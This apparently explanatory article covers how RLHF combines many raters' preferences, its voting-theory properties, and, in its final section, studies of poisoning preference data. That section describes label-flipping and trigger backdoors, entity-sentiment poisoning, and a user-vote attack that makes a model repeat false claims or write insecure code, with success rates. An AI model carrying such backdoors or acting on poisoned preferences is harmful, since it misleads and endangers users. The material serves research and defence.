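# Combining feedback from many human raters in AI training, and protecting it from bad feedback

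## How many people's judgements become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. It suits tasks where most people can tell a good result from a bad one but hardly anybody can write down the rule, such as answering a question tactfully. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three methods that developers apply to a language model once it has learned to predict text: training on example answers, training on human preferences (which includes RLHF), and training on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one stage among several, but it is still the stage at which the model acquires tone, helpfulness and other qualities that are hard to measure.

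Raters, the people who supply the judgements, include paid annotators and users of the product. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and they presume that the choice helps to train a later model. Raters disagree, make mistakes and sometimes mean harm. Training needs one signal, so a procedure called an aggregation rule has to turn their many judgements into a single label, score or model.

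### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day. The model writes two answers, A and B. Both give the limit, but only A adds a warning about alcohol and liver disease. A rater reads the question and both answers and picks A, which produces one comparison.

The developers next train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that puts out a single number in place of text: the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model:

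$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, a rater has an even chance of picking A. If A's score is 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

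Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices the raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one that he or she rejected. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this loss to train a model that summarised Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, took the method over for instructions of all kinds.

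A comparison shifts the reward model's scores more when the model gave that outcome a lower probability. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the slope of the loss is 0.12; if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the slope is 0.88. The judgement that contradicts the current scores therefore has about seven times as much influence as the one that confirms them, though the slope never exceeds 1.

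One rater can also supply many comparisons at once. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched its training data too closely to predict new judgements well. They then processed all the pairs from each prompt together and divided the loss by the number of pairs.

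Last comes the policy, the model that will talk to users. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. Stiennon and colleagues included a penalty, so that the policy maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. No rater sees most of the answers that this stage rewards. If the reward model has come to favour warnings, the policy will add warnings to answers on subjects that no rater ever considered, and the effects of a bad judgement can spread in the same way.

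Developers can also leave out the reward model, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. The policy that maximises the average of $R$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss then contains only the probabilities of the policy and the starting model, so DPO can minimise it by training the policy directly on the comparisons.

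Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for a long time hardly anybody trained policies directly on feedback. In their account, a separate reward model has practical advantages because developers can test it on its own and use it on behaviour that no human has judged. Both routes start from the same comparisons and the same assumption about how people choose, so the choice between them matters less for aggregation than one might expect.

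### Four places to combine judgements

Suppose five raters judge the painkiller answers, and three pick A and two pick B. The developers can combine these judgements at four points.

Developers can combine raters' judgements by majority vote before training starts. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the vote produces the label "A", and the reward model trains on that label exactly as it would on a unanimous one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts this binary label with a scalar one, which keeps the share of raters on each side. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% share means A's reward score is only 0.4 points higher.

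They can instead leave all five judgements in the data and let the loss combine them. This is called a pooled loss, and it is the usual practice. It doesn't record who made each comparison. If every comparison has equal weight, a rater who submits a thousand counts ten times as much as one who submits a hundred. Under some conditions, this equal weighting also ranks answers as a Borda count would, which is a voting rule that adds up each option's pairwise wins. A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can weight the loss by group. Coyne cites a method by Ramesh and colleagues (2024) that gives priority to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst.

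Developers can postpone the decision about how to combine judgements even further by modelling each rater separately. Gordon and colleagues introduced one such method, jury learning, in 2022, and Coyne also discusses it. A system models every annotator in the data set, and the developer then picks a jury by choosing which people or groups determine the result and in what proportion.

Developers can even keep several scores separate until they choose the policy. *Safe RLHF* (2023) kept judgements of helpfulness separate from judgements of harm and set the balance between them while the policy trained. Developers could do the same with groups of raters instead of qualities. Each group would get its own reward model, and developers would look for the policy with the highest average score across groups, or the one whose lowest group score is highest.

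The vote is the simplest of these methods, but it is often unavailable because it needs several judgements of the same item, and many data sets hold only one. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison so that they could get through as many comparisons as possible. Where enough comparisons had several labels, the most common of three matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. Comparisons from product users usually have only one judge, since nobody else took part in the conversation. If that judge chooses wrongly, there are no other judgements of the same item to outvote the mistake. It can only be corrected through the training loss, by other raters' choices on similar prompts.

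### How often raters agree

The early figures on rater agreement come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement.

Stiennon and colleagues then trained their labellers and monitored them closely. On choices between two summaries, where guessing gives 50% agreement, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, researchers with each other 73%, and labellers with each other 72%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had passed no screening test and supplied no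 training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, whom the company had not filtered for agreement.

Those figures are old, and the models of the time wrote much weaker text, but recent figures are no higher. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, to compare long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

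Researchers often convert such rates to kappa, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Here kappa was 0.43 overall, with 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for 400 comparisons of dialogue in dementia care, again with three raters each. Persuasion seems even harder to agree on. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time.

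Tasks and raters differ too much between these studies to show a trend. Agreement has not visibly risen, perhaps partly because the pairs are harder to judge. Lv and colleagues kept the two best reports for each question because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner.

They also treat their 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. That bound seems too low, because each label is the majority view of at least three experts, and a majority is usually more consistent than one person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, far more often than two humans matched each other.

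A developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different standards. Suppose that all raters share one standard but each makes random mistakes on 16% of items. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of raters hold a standard opposite to everyone else's. Two raters drawn at random agree when they belong to the same group, again with probability 0.73. The difference matters because a majority vote corrects most of the errors in the first case but removes the minority's view from the data in the second.

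Discussion could resolve part of the disagreement, at least for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers who had discussed comparisons with one another agreed on about 95% of them.

### Careless, idiosyncratic, extreme, strategic and poisoned feedback

Most people would pick A over B, the painkiller answer without the warning. A rater who picks B may have been careless and clicked without reading. Or the rater may have read both answers closely and picked B out of a sincere belief that warnings are condescending to adults. A rater of this second kind is idiosyncratic, which means their judgements follow a standard that few others share.

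A strategic rater misreports their judgement to move the trained model towards what they want. For example, a rater who wants slightly shorter answers may pick the shortest one every time, even when it is plainly worse, to offset colleagues who like long ones. Poisoned feedback is meant to make the trained model behave badly. In this case, the rater picks B because people who miss the warning may come to harm. These four cases look the same in the data because each adds a row that ranks B above A.

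Unlike the other kinds, extreme feedback is defined by its size rather than the rater's motive, so an extreme rater may be sincere, careless or hostile. A rater can't give extreme feedback through a single choice between two answers, but can do so on a rating scale or by submitting thousands of comparisons from one account.

Three properties describe how well an aggregation rule withstands such feedback. If the share of bad raters exceeds the rule's breakdown point, they can make its output wrong. A rule has bounded influence if no single rater, however extreme, can move the output by more than a fixed amount. It is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. These properties don't determine how to handle the idiosyncratic rater, because it is not yet clear that this rater has done anything wrong.

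### When a dissenting judgement is an error

Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that the answer depends on the raters' role, and he distinguishes three.

In the first, extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. He puts InstructGPT here. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this view, a judgement is an error if the designers would have judged otherwise, even if every rater gave it, and the designers may overrule it.

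Raters may also supply evidence, meaning information the designers lack. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work this way, since the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. What a dissenting judgement means then depends on what the evidence is about. The safe dose of a painkiller, for example, is a matter of fact. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of raters is more reliable than one alone if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Dissent is then probably error, but the dissenter may be the only pharmacist in the pool, which is why Coyne would select raters for expertise on such questions.

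When the question is whether a joke offends people, however, the fact to record is the spread of opinion in a community, including a minority of 16%. A binary vote would misrepresent that spread, so he recommends keeping the share of votes for each answer.

The third role is authority, in which raters make a decision rather than inform it. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose standing comes from representing the public and from the developers' consent to follow its decisions. A rater who is outvoted has not made an error, so it makes little sense to check the quality of the work by measuring agreement. A judgement about harm must still express a reasonable view of harm, which would seem to exclude poisoned feedback even from a representative panel.

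Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles that raters can play. Removing raters who disagree with the designers is sound practice when the raters' role is to extend the designers' own judgement, but it defeats the purpose if the developer also wants to know, or claims to follow, what the public thinks.

Coyne proposes dividing the rater's task into separate qualities and treating each according to its role. Designers would decide on tone, judgements of medical accuracy would count as evidence about facts, judgements of offensiveness would count as evidence about community standards, and an authoritative panel would settle questions of political controversy. He concedes that someone must still decide how much weight each quality gets. Most existing data came from broader questions. InstructGPT's labellers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not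 clearly told whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement rates.

*Safe RLHF* reports a result that fits that suspicion, though it tested narrower questions rather than clearer roles. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

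## What the standard training loss does when raters disagree

A developer who pools all raters' comparisons is using a voting rule, usually without intending to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this rule is Borda count, which ranks answers by their total pairwise wins. They assumed that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that there are enough comparisons to estimate reliably how often raters prefer one answer to another, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

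### Why the loss counts wins

Take one prompt with a handful of answers, and let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply a share of their own, $\sigma(r(a)-r(c))$. If the score of $a$ rises slightly, the loss on this pair changes in proportion to the implied share minus the actual one. At the minimum these differences add up to zero for each answer, so

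$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The right-hand side is $a$'s number of wins per rater, and the left-hand side is the number predicted from the scores. Training therefore makes each answer's predicted total match its actual total, but the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong as long as the errors cancel.

It remains to show that more wins mean a higher score. Add ½ to both sides, as if each answer had also tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes $h(r(a))$, where $h(t)=\sum_c \sigma(t-r(c))$ and the sum now runs over all the answers. This function is the same for every answer, and it increases with $t$. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score. (The original proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists and doesn't affect the ranking.)

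### Five raters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people who rank colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats green five times and blue twice, for a total of seven wins. Blue beats each of the other colours three times, for a total of six, and green's only two wins are against blue. The pooled loss ranks red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours.

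Solving the equations above gives red a score of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. These scores match none of the actual shares:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first colour | Share implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's unanimous win over green raises its score, and because the same score is used in every comparison, red also rises against blue. Reinforcement learning enlarges red's small lead of 0.3 points over blue. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1 and a starting model that names the colours equally often, the trained policy would answer "red" about 21 times as often as "blue".

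If green is removed, two raters prefer red and three prefer blue, so blue wins. The winner depends on whether green was in the data, even though no rater has changed their mind about red and blue. Voting theorists call this a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced both outcomes with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using 2,048 comparisons they generated from such rankings. The policy almost always answered "red" when the data included all three colours, and it answered "blue" when the data included only two.

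One argument for red is that none of the five raters put it last, whereas two put blue last, and a developer may want answers that hardly anybody hates. Green's role is harder to defend, because the pool of answers often depends on what a language model happens to write.

The winner also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they compare red with blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, blue wins with the same five opinions. A developer who doesn't control these frequencies can't assume that training has carried out a Borda count.

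### Strong preferences and mixed standards

The standard loss gives every preference the same weight, however strongly the rater holds it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Poorer users badly need that information, but they are outnumbered, so training on the pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

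A majority vote would make the same choice, but Borda count can also pick the wrong answer when the majority and the average benefit favor the same one. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value answer $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer $b$ is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, and $c$ is worth 2 to everybody. Answer $a$ has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. But 40% prefer $b$ to $a$ and 90% prefer $b$ to $c$, so $b$ gets 1.3 wins per rater against 1.2 for $a$, and Borda count ranks $b$ first.

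In general, no other way of using the comparisons can fix this. Suppose half the raters gain 3 from $b$ rather than $a$ and half lose 1. The comparisons split evenly, but $b$ is better on average. If instead half gain 1 and half lose 3, the comparisons still split evenly, but $b$ is worse on average. The ranking by wins does match the ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as simple random error might. The pooled loss therefore works better when raters are careless than when they sincerely hold different standards.

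Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on data that mixed two standards. Anthropic's raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard, so that a prompt's topic wouldn't indicate which standard applied. They then measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The rate was 52.4% after training on helpfulness alone, 3.7% on harmlessness alone, and 25.1% on both.

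Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide spread indicates disagreement, even if nobody recorded which standard each rater used. When they judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its spread, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The drawback of this caution, when data comes from many people, is that an answer's score will drop sharply if a small group condemns it, whether that group is sincere or malicious.

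### When the reward model can't score every answer separately

A reward model used in practice can't just store a separate score for each answer, because it must also score answers that nobody has judged. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple model with this limit. The model describes each answer by a list of features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training sets only the weights, much like training the last layer of a language model while the rest stays frozen.

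They hold training losses to two requirements, or axioms. Unanimity (economists say Pareto optimality) requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires training to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it.

Borda count already violates the majority axiom, as the colours example shows, but it respects unanimity. If everybody prefers $a$ to $c$, then $a$ beats any third answer at least as often as $c$ does, and it also beats $c$, so its Borda score is higher. Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, the pooled loss can violate both axioms. So can any other convex loss that never falls as the scores contradict a comparison more strongly, except for trivial losses that are minimised by giving every answer a reward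 of zero.

Their construction uses two features and six answers. With numbers filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Three answers have the features $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. A majority of 60% ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. The pooled loss then fits best with weights of about 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second.
2. Each answer gets a near-copy. The copies of $a$ and $b$ have slightly less of the first feature. The copy of $c$ sits at $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny.
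3. Suppose the majority weights the features 1 and 3, and the minority weights them −1 and 0. Both groups then prefer the copy of $c$ to $c$ itself, while they disagree about every other pair.
4. Because the copies are so close to the originals, the best weights hardly move. The copy of $c$ scores about $-0.27\varepsilon$, which is below $c$, although every rater prefers it.

The majority's full ranking was also available, since weights of 1 and 3 produce it, so the example breaks both axioms at once.

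*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss penalizes a large score difference in either direction, which limits the overall size of the weights. Within that limit, pairs that differ a lot, or in a common direction, have the most influence on how training sets the weights, while a tiny difference on which all raters agree has almost none.

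A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity and majority consistency can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and that unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given suitable limits on their parameters. They prove that a bad data set exists, and its size grows with the model. For polynomials of degree $d$, it has $d(d+1)+2$ answers. The proofs don't establish how often training goes wrong on ordinary data. Ge and colleagues likewise stress that their results are theoretical.

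Hollender and Kraiczy then change the data instead of the loss. If the differences between compared answers point in all directions equally often and all have the same length, linear rewards satisfy unanimity again, under some further assumptions. Majority consistency can still fail. No developer's data will look exactly like this, but the result suggests that choosing or reweighting pairs could help without a new training method. Their voters are written principles such as helpfulness and honesty. The unanimity axiom suits these better than a large crowd, because one answer may well be better on all of three principles, but thousands of raters will almost never all prefer the same answer.

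Ge and colleagues prove that training on majorities alone, counting each pair once in the direction that most raters chose, restores majority consistency for linear rewards. But no rule that uses only the majority directions can guarantee unanimity in their model, because such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

Ge and colleagues give up loss minimisation to satisfy both axioms. Their rule fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the answer that beats the most others by majority, among the answers that some set of weights can place there. The rule never overrides a unanimous preference, and a computer can apply it efficiently. It is harder to get the majority's preference on every pair, which the rule requires and data sets with single judgements don't supply. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing majorities by sampling, or predicting each rater's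 full ranking from the comparisons they made.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write several versions of the same answer, and Borda count gives an answer credit for each version it beats. Suppose we add three near-copies of blue to the five-voter example, and raters choose between near-copies at random. Two voters prefer red to each copy, so red's total rises from 7 to 13. Each version of blue gains an average of 2.5 wins against each of the other three versions and ends with 13.5, so blue now wins even though the raters' preferences between red and blue haven't changed.

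Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the pooled loss has this weakness even when copies are arbitrarily close to the original. They propose a loss that gives each answer a weight and multiplies every comparison by the weights of its two answers. The method places answers in a space where similar ones lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

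In the paper's illustration, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners. The two opposite corners have weights of 0.375 each, and the corner between them has 0.25. When a near-copy is added next to one of the opposite corners, the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and its original falls to 0.025, while the other two answers only drop to 0.34 and 0.24. Because the total weight of each region barely changes, the scores barely change either. A close enough copy is guaranteed to change every existing score by an arbitrarily small amount.

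The reweighted loss still ranks answers by wins, but it weights each win by the opponent. If the three colours occupy equal shares of the space, the four versions of blue together get a third of the weight, and red wins as it did before the copies were added. The method makes the outcome stable but doesn't ensure that the majority's choice wins.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted losses on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After standard training, descriptions about romance scored highest. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, standard training gave the highest scores to descriptions about art instead. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

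This test used one prompt and simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Their theory also assumes that every pair of answers is compared many times, but each answer in the test appeared in only one comparison, as often happens in practice. They suggest grouping similar answers first. The method also assumes that raters judge similar answers alike. That is probably true of two descriptions of Paris that differ by an adjective, but it may not be true of two answers about a painkiller that differ by one zero in the dose, even though a text-similarity measure could rate them as very similar.

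### Maximal lotteries and self-play

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the voting rule itself. A lottery, in their terms, gives each possible answer a probability, which is also what a policy does. Let $M(a,b)$ be the number of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A lottery $\pi$ is maximal if

$$\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\, M(a,b)\, \pi'(b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi'$$

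This can be pictured as a game in which two players each name an answer without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose answer more raters prefer scores points equal to the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. In the five-voter example, blue beats each of the other colours by three to two, so a player who always names blue can't lose. Red's five-to-nil win over green doesn't help against an opponent who never names green, and blue remains the best choice if green is removed.

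Sometimes no answer beats all the others. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green, Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one. The maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance. Borda count leaves a three-way tie, which random variation in training will break. In the experiment with Gemma, the model given standard training answered green every time.

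If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. Exact duplicates don't affect the outcome, even though the rule doesn't measure similarity. The rule also respects unanimity and a probabilistic form of independence from irrelevant alternatives. Brandl and Brandt proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions about how people rank lotteries, no other rule that treats all voters alike has both properties.

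With billions of possible answers, there is unlikely to be one that beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore point to the smallest group of answers in which each member beats every answer outside the group. For a summary of the French Revolution, that group might be a collection of good summaries, any of which they would accept.

A developer can't list all the margins for a language model, but can approximate the lottery by training. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the reward model with a preference model. This takes two answers and estimates the probability $P(a \succ b)$ that a rater prefers the first. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

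$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\, P(a \succ b)\, \pi'(b)$$

If indifferent raters choose at random, $P(a \succ b)$ is ½ plus the margin divided by twice the number of raters. Adding a constant to the payoffs and rescaling them doesn't change the optimal strategy, so the solution is a maximal lottery.

Self-play is one way to find it. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is its average probability of beating the others. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-reward answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated policy. At first this resembles a Borda count. If the policy names the three colours equally often, red earns the highest reward because it beats green so often. But green always earns less than red and becomes rarer. Once green makes up less than 20% of the policy's answers, blue earns more than red, and training favours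 blue from then on. The pooled loss doesn't correct itself this way because its pool of opponents stays fixed.

When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma by self-play, the policy answered "blue" almost every time, whether or not the data included green, and it named each colour about a third of the time in the cyclic case. The comparison with standard training was not quite even, because standard training had to learn a reward model, while self-play read the share of voters for each pair directly from a table of the data. Such a table is easy to make for three colours. For open-ended text, a developer would need a learned preference model, and the experiment didn't test how errors in that model affect the result.

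The lottery also takes more computation to train. To compare ten answers, a reward model computes ten scores, while a preference model has to judge 45 pairs. The self-play algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it passed through, which a product with a single model would have to approximate. Where majorities form a cycle, users may get different answers to the same question by design.

The lottery does little for raters in the minority. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, it picks that answer every time, so the chatbot for college applicants would still leave out the Pell Grant. A developer who wants the policy to reflect the spread of opinion on a contested question needs a different rule.

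The voters in the Gemma experiment were synthetic and always reported their rankings truthfully, so it offers no evidence about corrupted raters. A small calculation gives some reason for concern. It starts with twenty honest raters in the same proportions as before, eight who rank red, green, blue and twelve who rank blue, red, green. Five more raters want the model to answer "green" and rank green first, blue second and red last. With these five added, blue beats red by 17 to 8, red beats green by 20 to 5, and green beats blue by 13 to 12.

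That is a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives blue 60%, green 36% and red 4%. Five raters, a fifth of the total, have raised green's share from zero to 36%, although every honest rater prefers red to green. Under the pooled loss, the same five would have changed the winner from red to blue, by 29 wins to 28, with green far behind at 18. The lottery isn't always the weaker rule. If fourteen of the honest raters, instead of twelve, had held the blue-first ranking, blue would have beaten both other colours and the five would have gained nothing.

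## How much poisoned feedback it takes to change a model

The five hostile raters in the last example made up a fifth of the pool, but an attacker who targets a commercial model will usually control a far smaller share. Since 2023, researchers have measured how little corrupted preference data is enough to change a model by training models on it and comparing them with models trained on clean data. Their figures range from 0.3% of the comparisons to 5% and more, partly because they gave the attacker different powers. Some attackers could reverse other people's labels, some could write new comparisons, and in one study they could only vote on the model's own answers.

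### Early experiments

RankPoison, one of the first attacks, reversed labels without changing the answers. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it to make a model write longer answers, but only to questions that began with a particular common word. Such a cue is called a trigger, and behaviour that appears only with the trigger is a backdoor. The poisoned model wrote longer answers than the clean model on 70.15% of test prompts with the trigger and 54.37% without it, which is close to the 50% expected from two equally wordy models.

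In the same year, Rando and Tramèr pursued a more dangerous goal by poisoning preference data so that a trigger would make a model comply with harmful requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites their work to show that such an attack is hard to carry through reinforcement learning, and reports the same difficulty.

An attacker can also add comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues added pairs that taught a reward model to favour answers that mentioned a chosen entity in a positive or negative light. The poisoned reward models were about as accurate on clean comparisons as unpoisoned ones, so a developer who tested them only on ordinary data would not have noticed the attack.

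In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), Wu and colleagues achieved their malicious goal every time by poisoning 0.3% of the data. This was the most extreme case in tests on autonomous control, recommendation systems and text, so it is not a typical result or an estimate for chatbots. The best method for choosing which data to poison also varied by domain.

Which labels are poisoned can matter as much as how many. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers reversed 0.5%, 1%, 2.5% or 5% of a reward model's training labels to weaken its judgement of safety. When they chose the labels by reward, the safety score fell from 89.86 at the lowest rate to 77.70 at the highest. The score for ordinary chat fell further, from 88.83 to 57.54, which would reveal the attack. When they chose the labels using safety-related features inside the reward model, they could lower the safety score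 and, at some rates, keep the chat score close to its unpoisoned level.

In *PoisonBench* (2024), the broadest of these early studies, Fu and colleagues tried two types of attack in eight scenarios on 21 models. They found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect. "Log-linear" can mean that each doubling of the share adds about the same amount to the effect, or that each extra percentage point multiplies the effect by about the same factor. Either way, the relationship gives no cut-off below which poisoned data would be harmless.

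Fu and colleagues also found that size alone didn't protect a model. The preprint states that more parameters do "not inherently" make a model more resilient, and the published version of *PoisonBench*, with 22 models, softens this to "not always". Later results are just as mixed. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) reversed 5% of the labels in two data sets with the RankPoison method and trained three models by DPO. On Anthropic's data, answers grew 55% longer for the smallest model, 108% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 163% for one with 13 billion, though the last two figures are noisy. On the other data set, answers grew less in the larger models, with increases of 44%, 29% and 25% from smallest to largest.

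### What a user can do with votes alone

All of these attackers could change the training data directly, but a product user can only type prompts and rate the replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a study from MIT, tested whether such a user can still make a model repeat false claims or write insecure code.

They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on another model of that size. Most runs used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public data set and stood in for ordinary users' feedback. Each example had a prompt, one answer and an upvote or downvote. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that doesn't need pairs of answers. It makes upvoted answers more probable and downvoted answers less probable, relative to the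 starting model.

To find an upper limit, they first gave the attacker privileged access to write the poisoned answers straight into the training set. The trained model chose the false claim in 97% of two-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

An attacker with user access can't write the model's answers, so the model has to produce the false claim before the attacker can upvote it. Hillel and colleagues used prompts that led Zephyr to give the false answer in 68% of attempts, the other small model in 47%, and GPT-5, which they used only for this step, in 43%. At those rates, a user would need roughly 300 to 470 attempts to get 200 false answers to upvote.

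The results with user access were weaker and much less even:

| Attacker's access | Subject of the poisoned feedback | Bad option chosen in two-choice questions | Bad content in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write training answers | Invented animals | 97% | 93% |
| Votes only | Invented animals | 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect with up to 5,000 examples |
| Votes only | False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No clear effect with up to 5,000 examples |
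| Votes only | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

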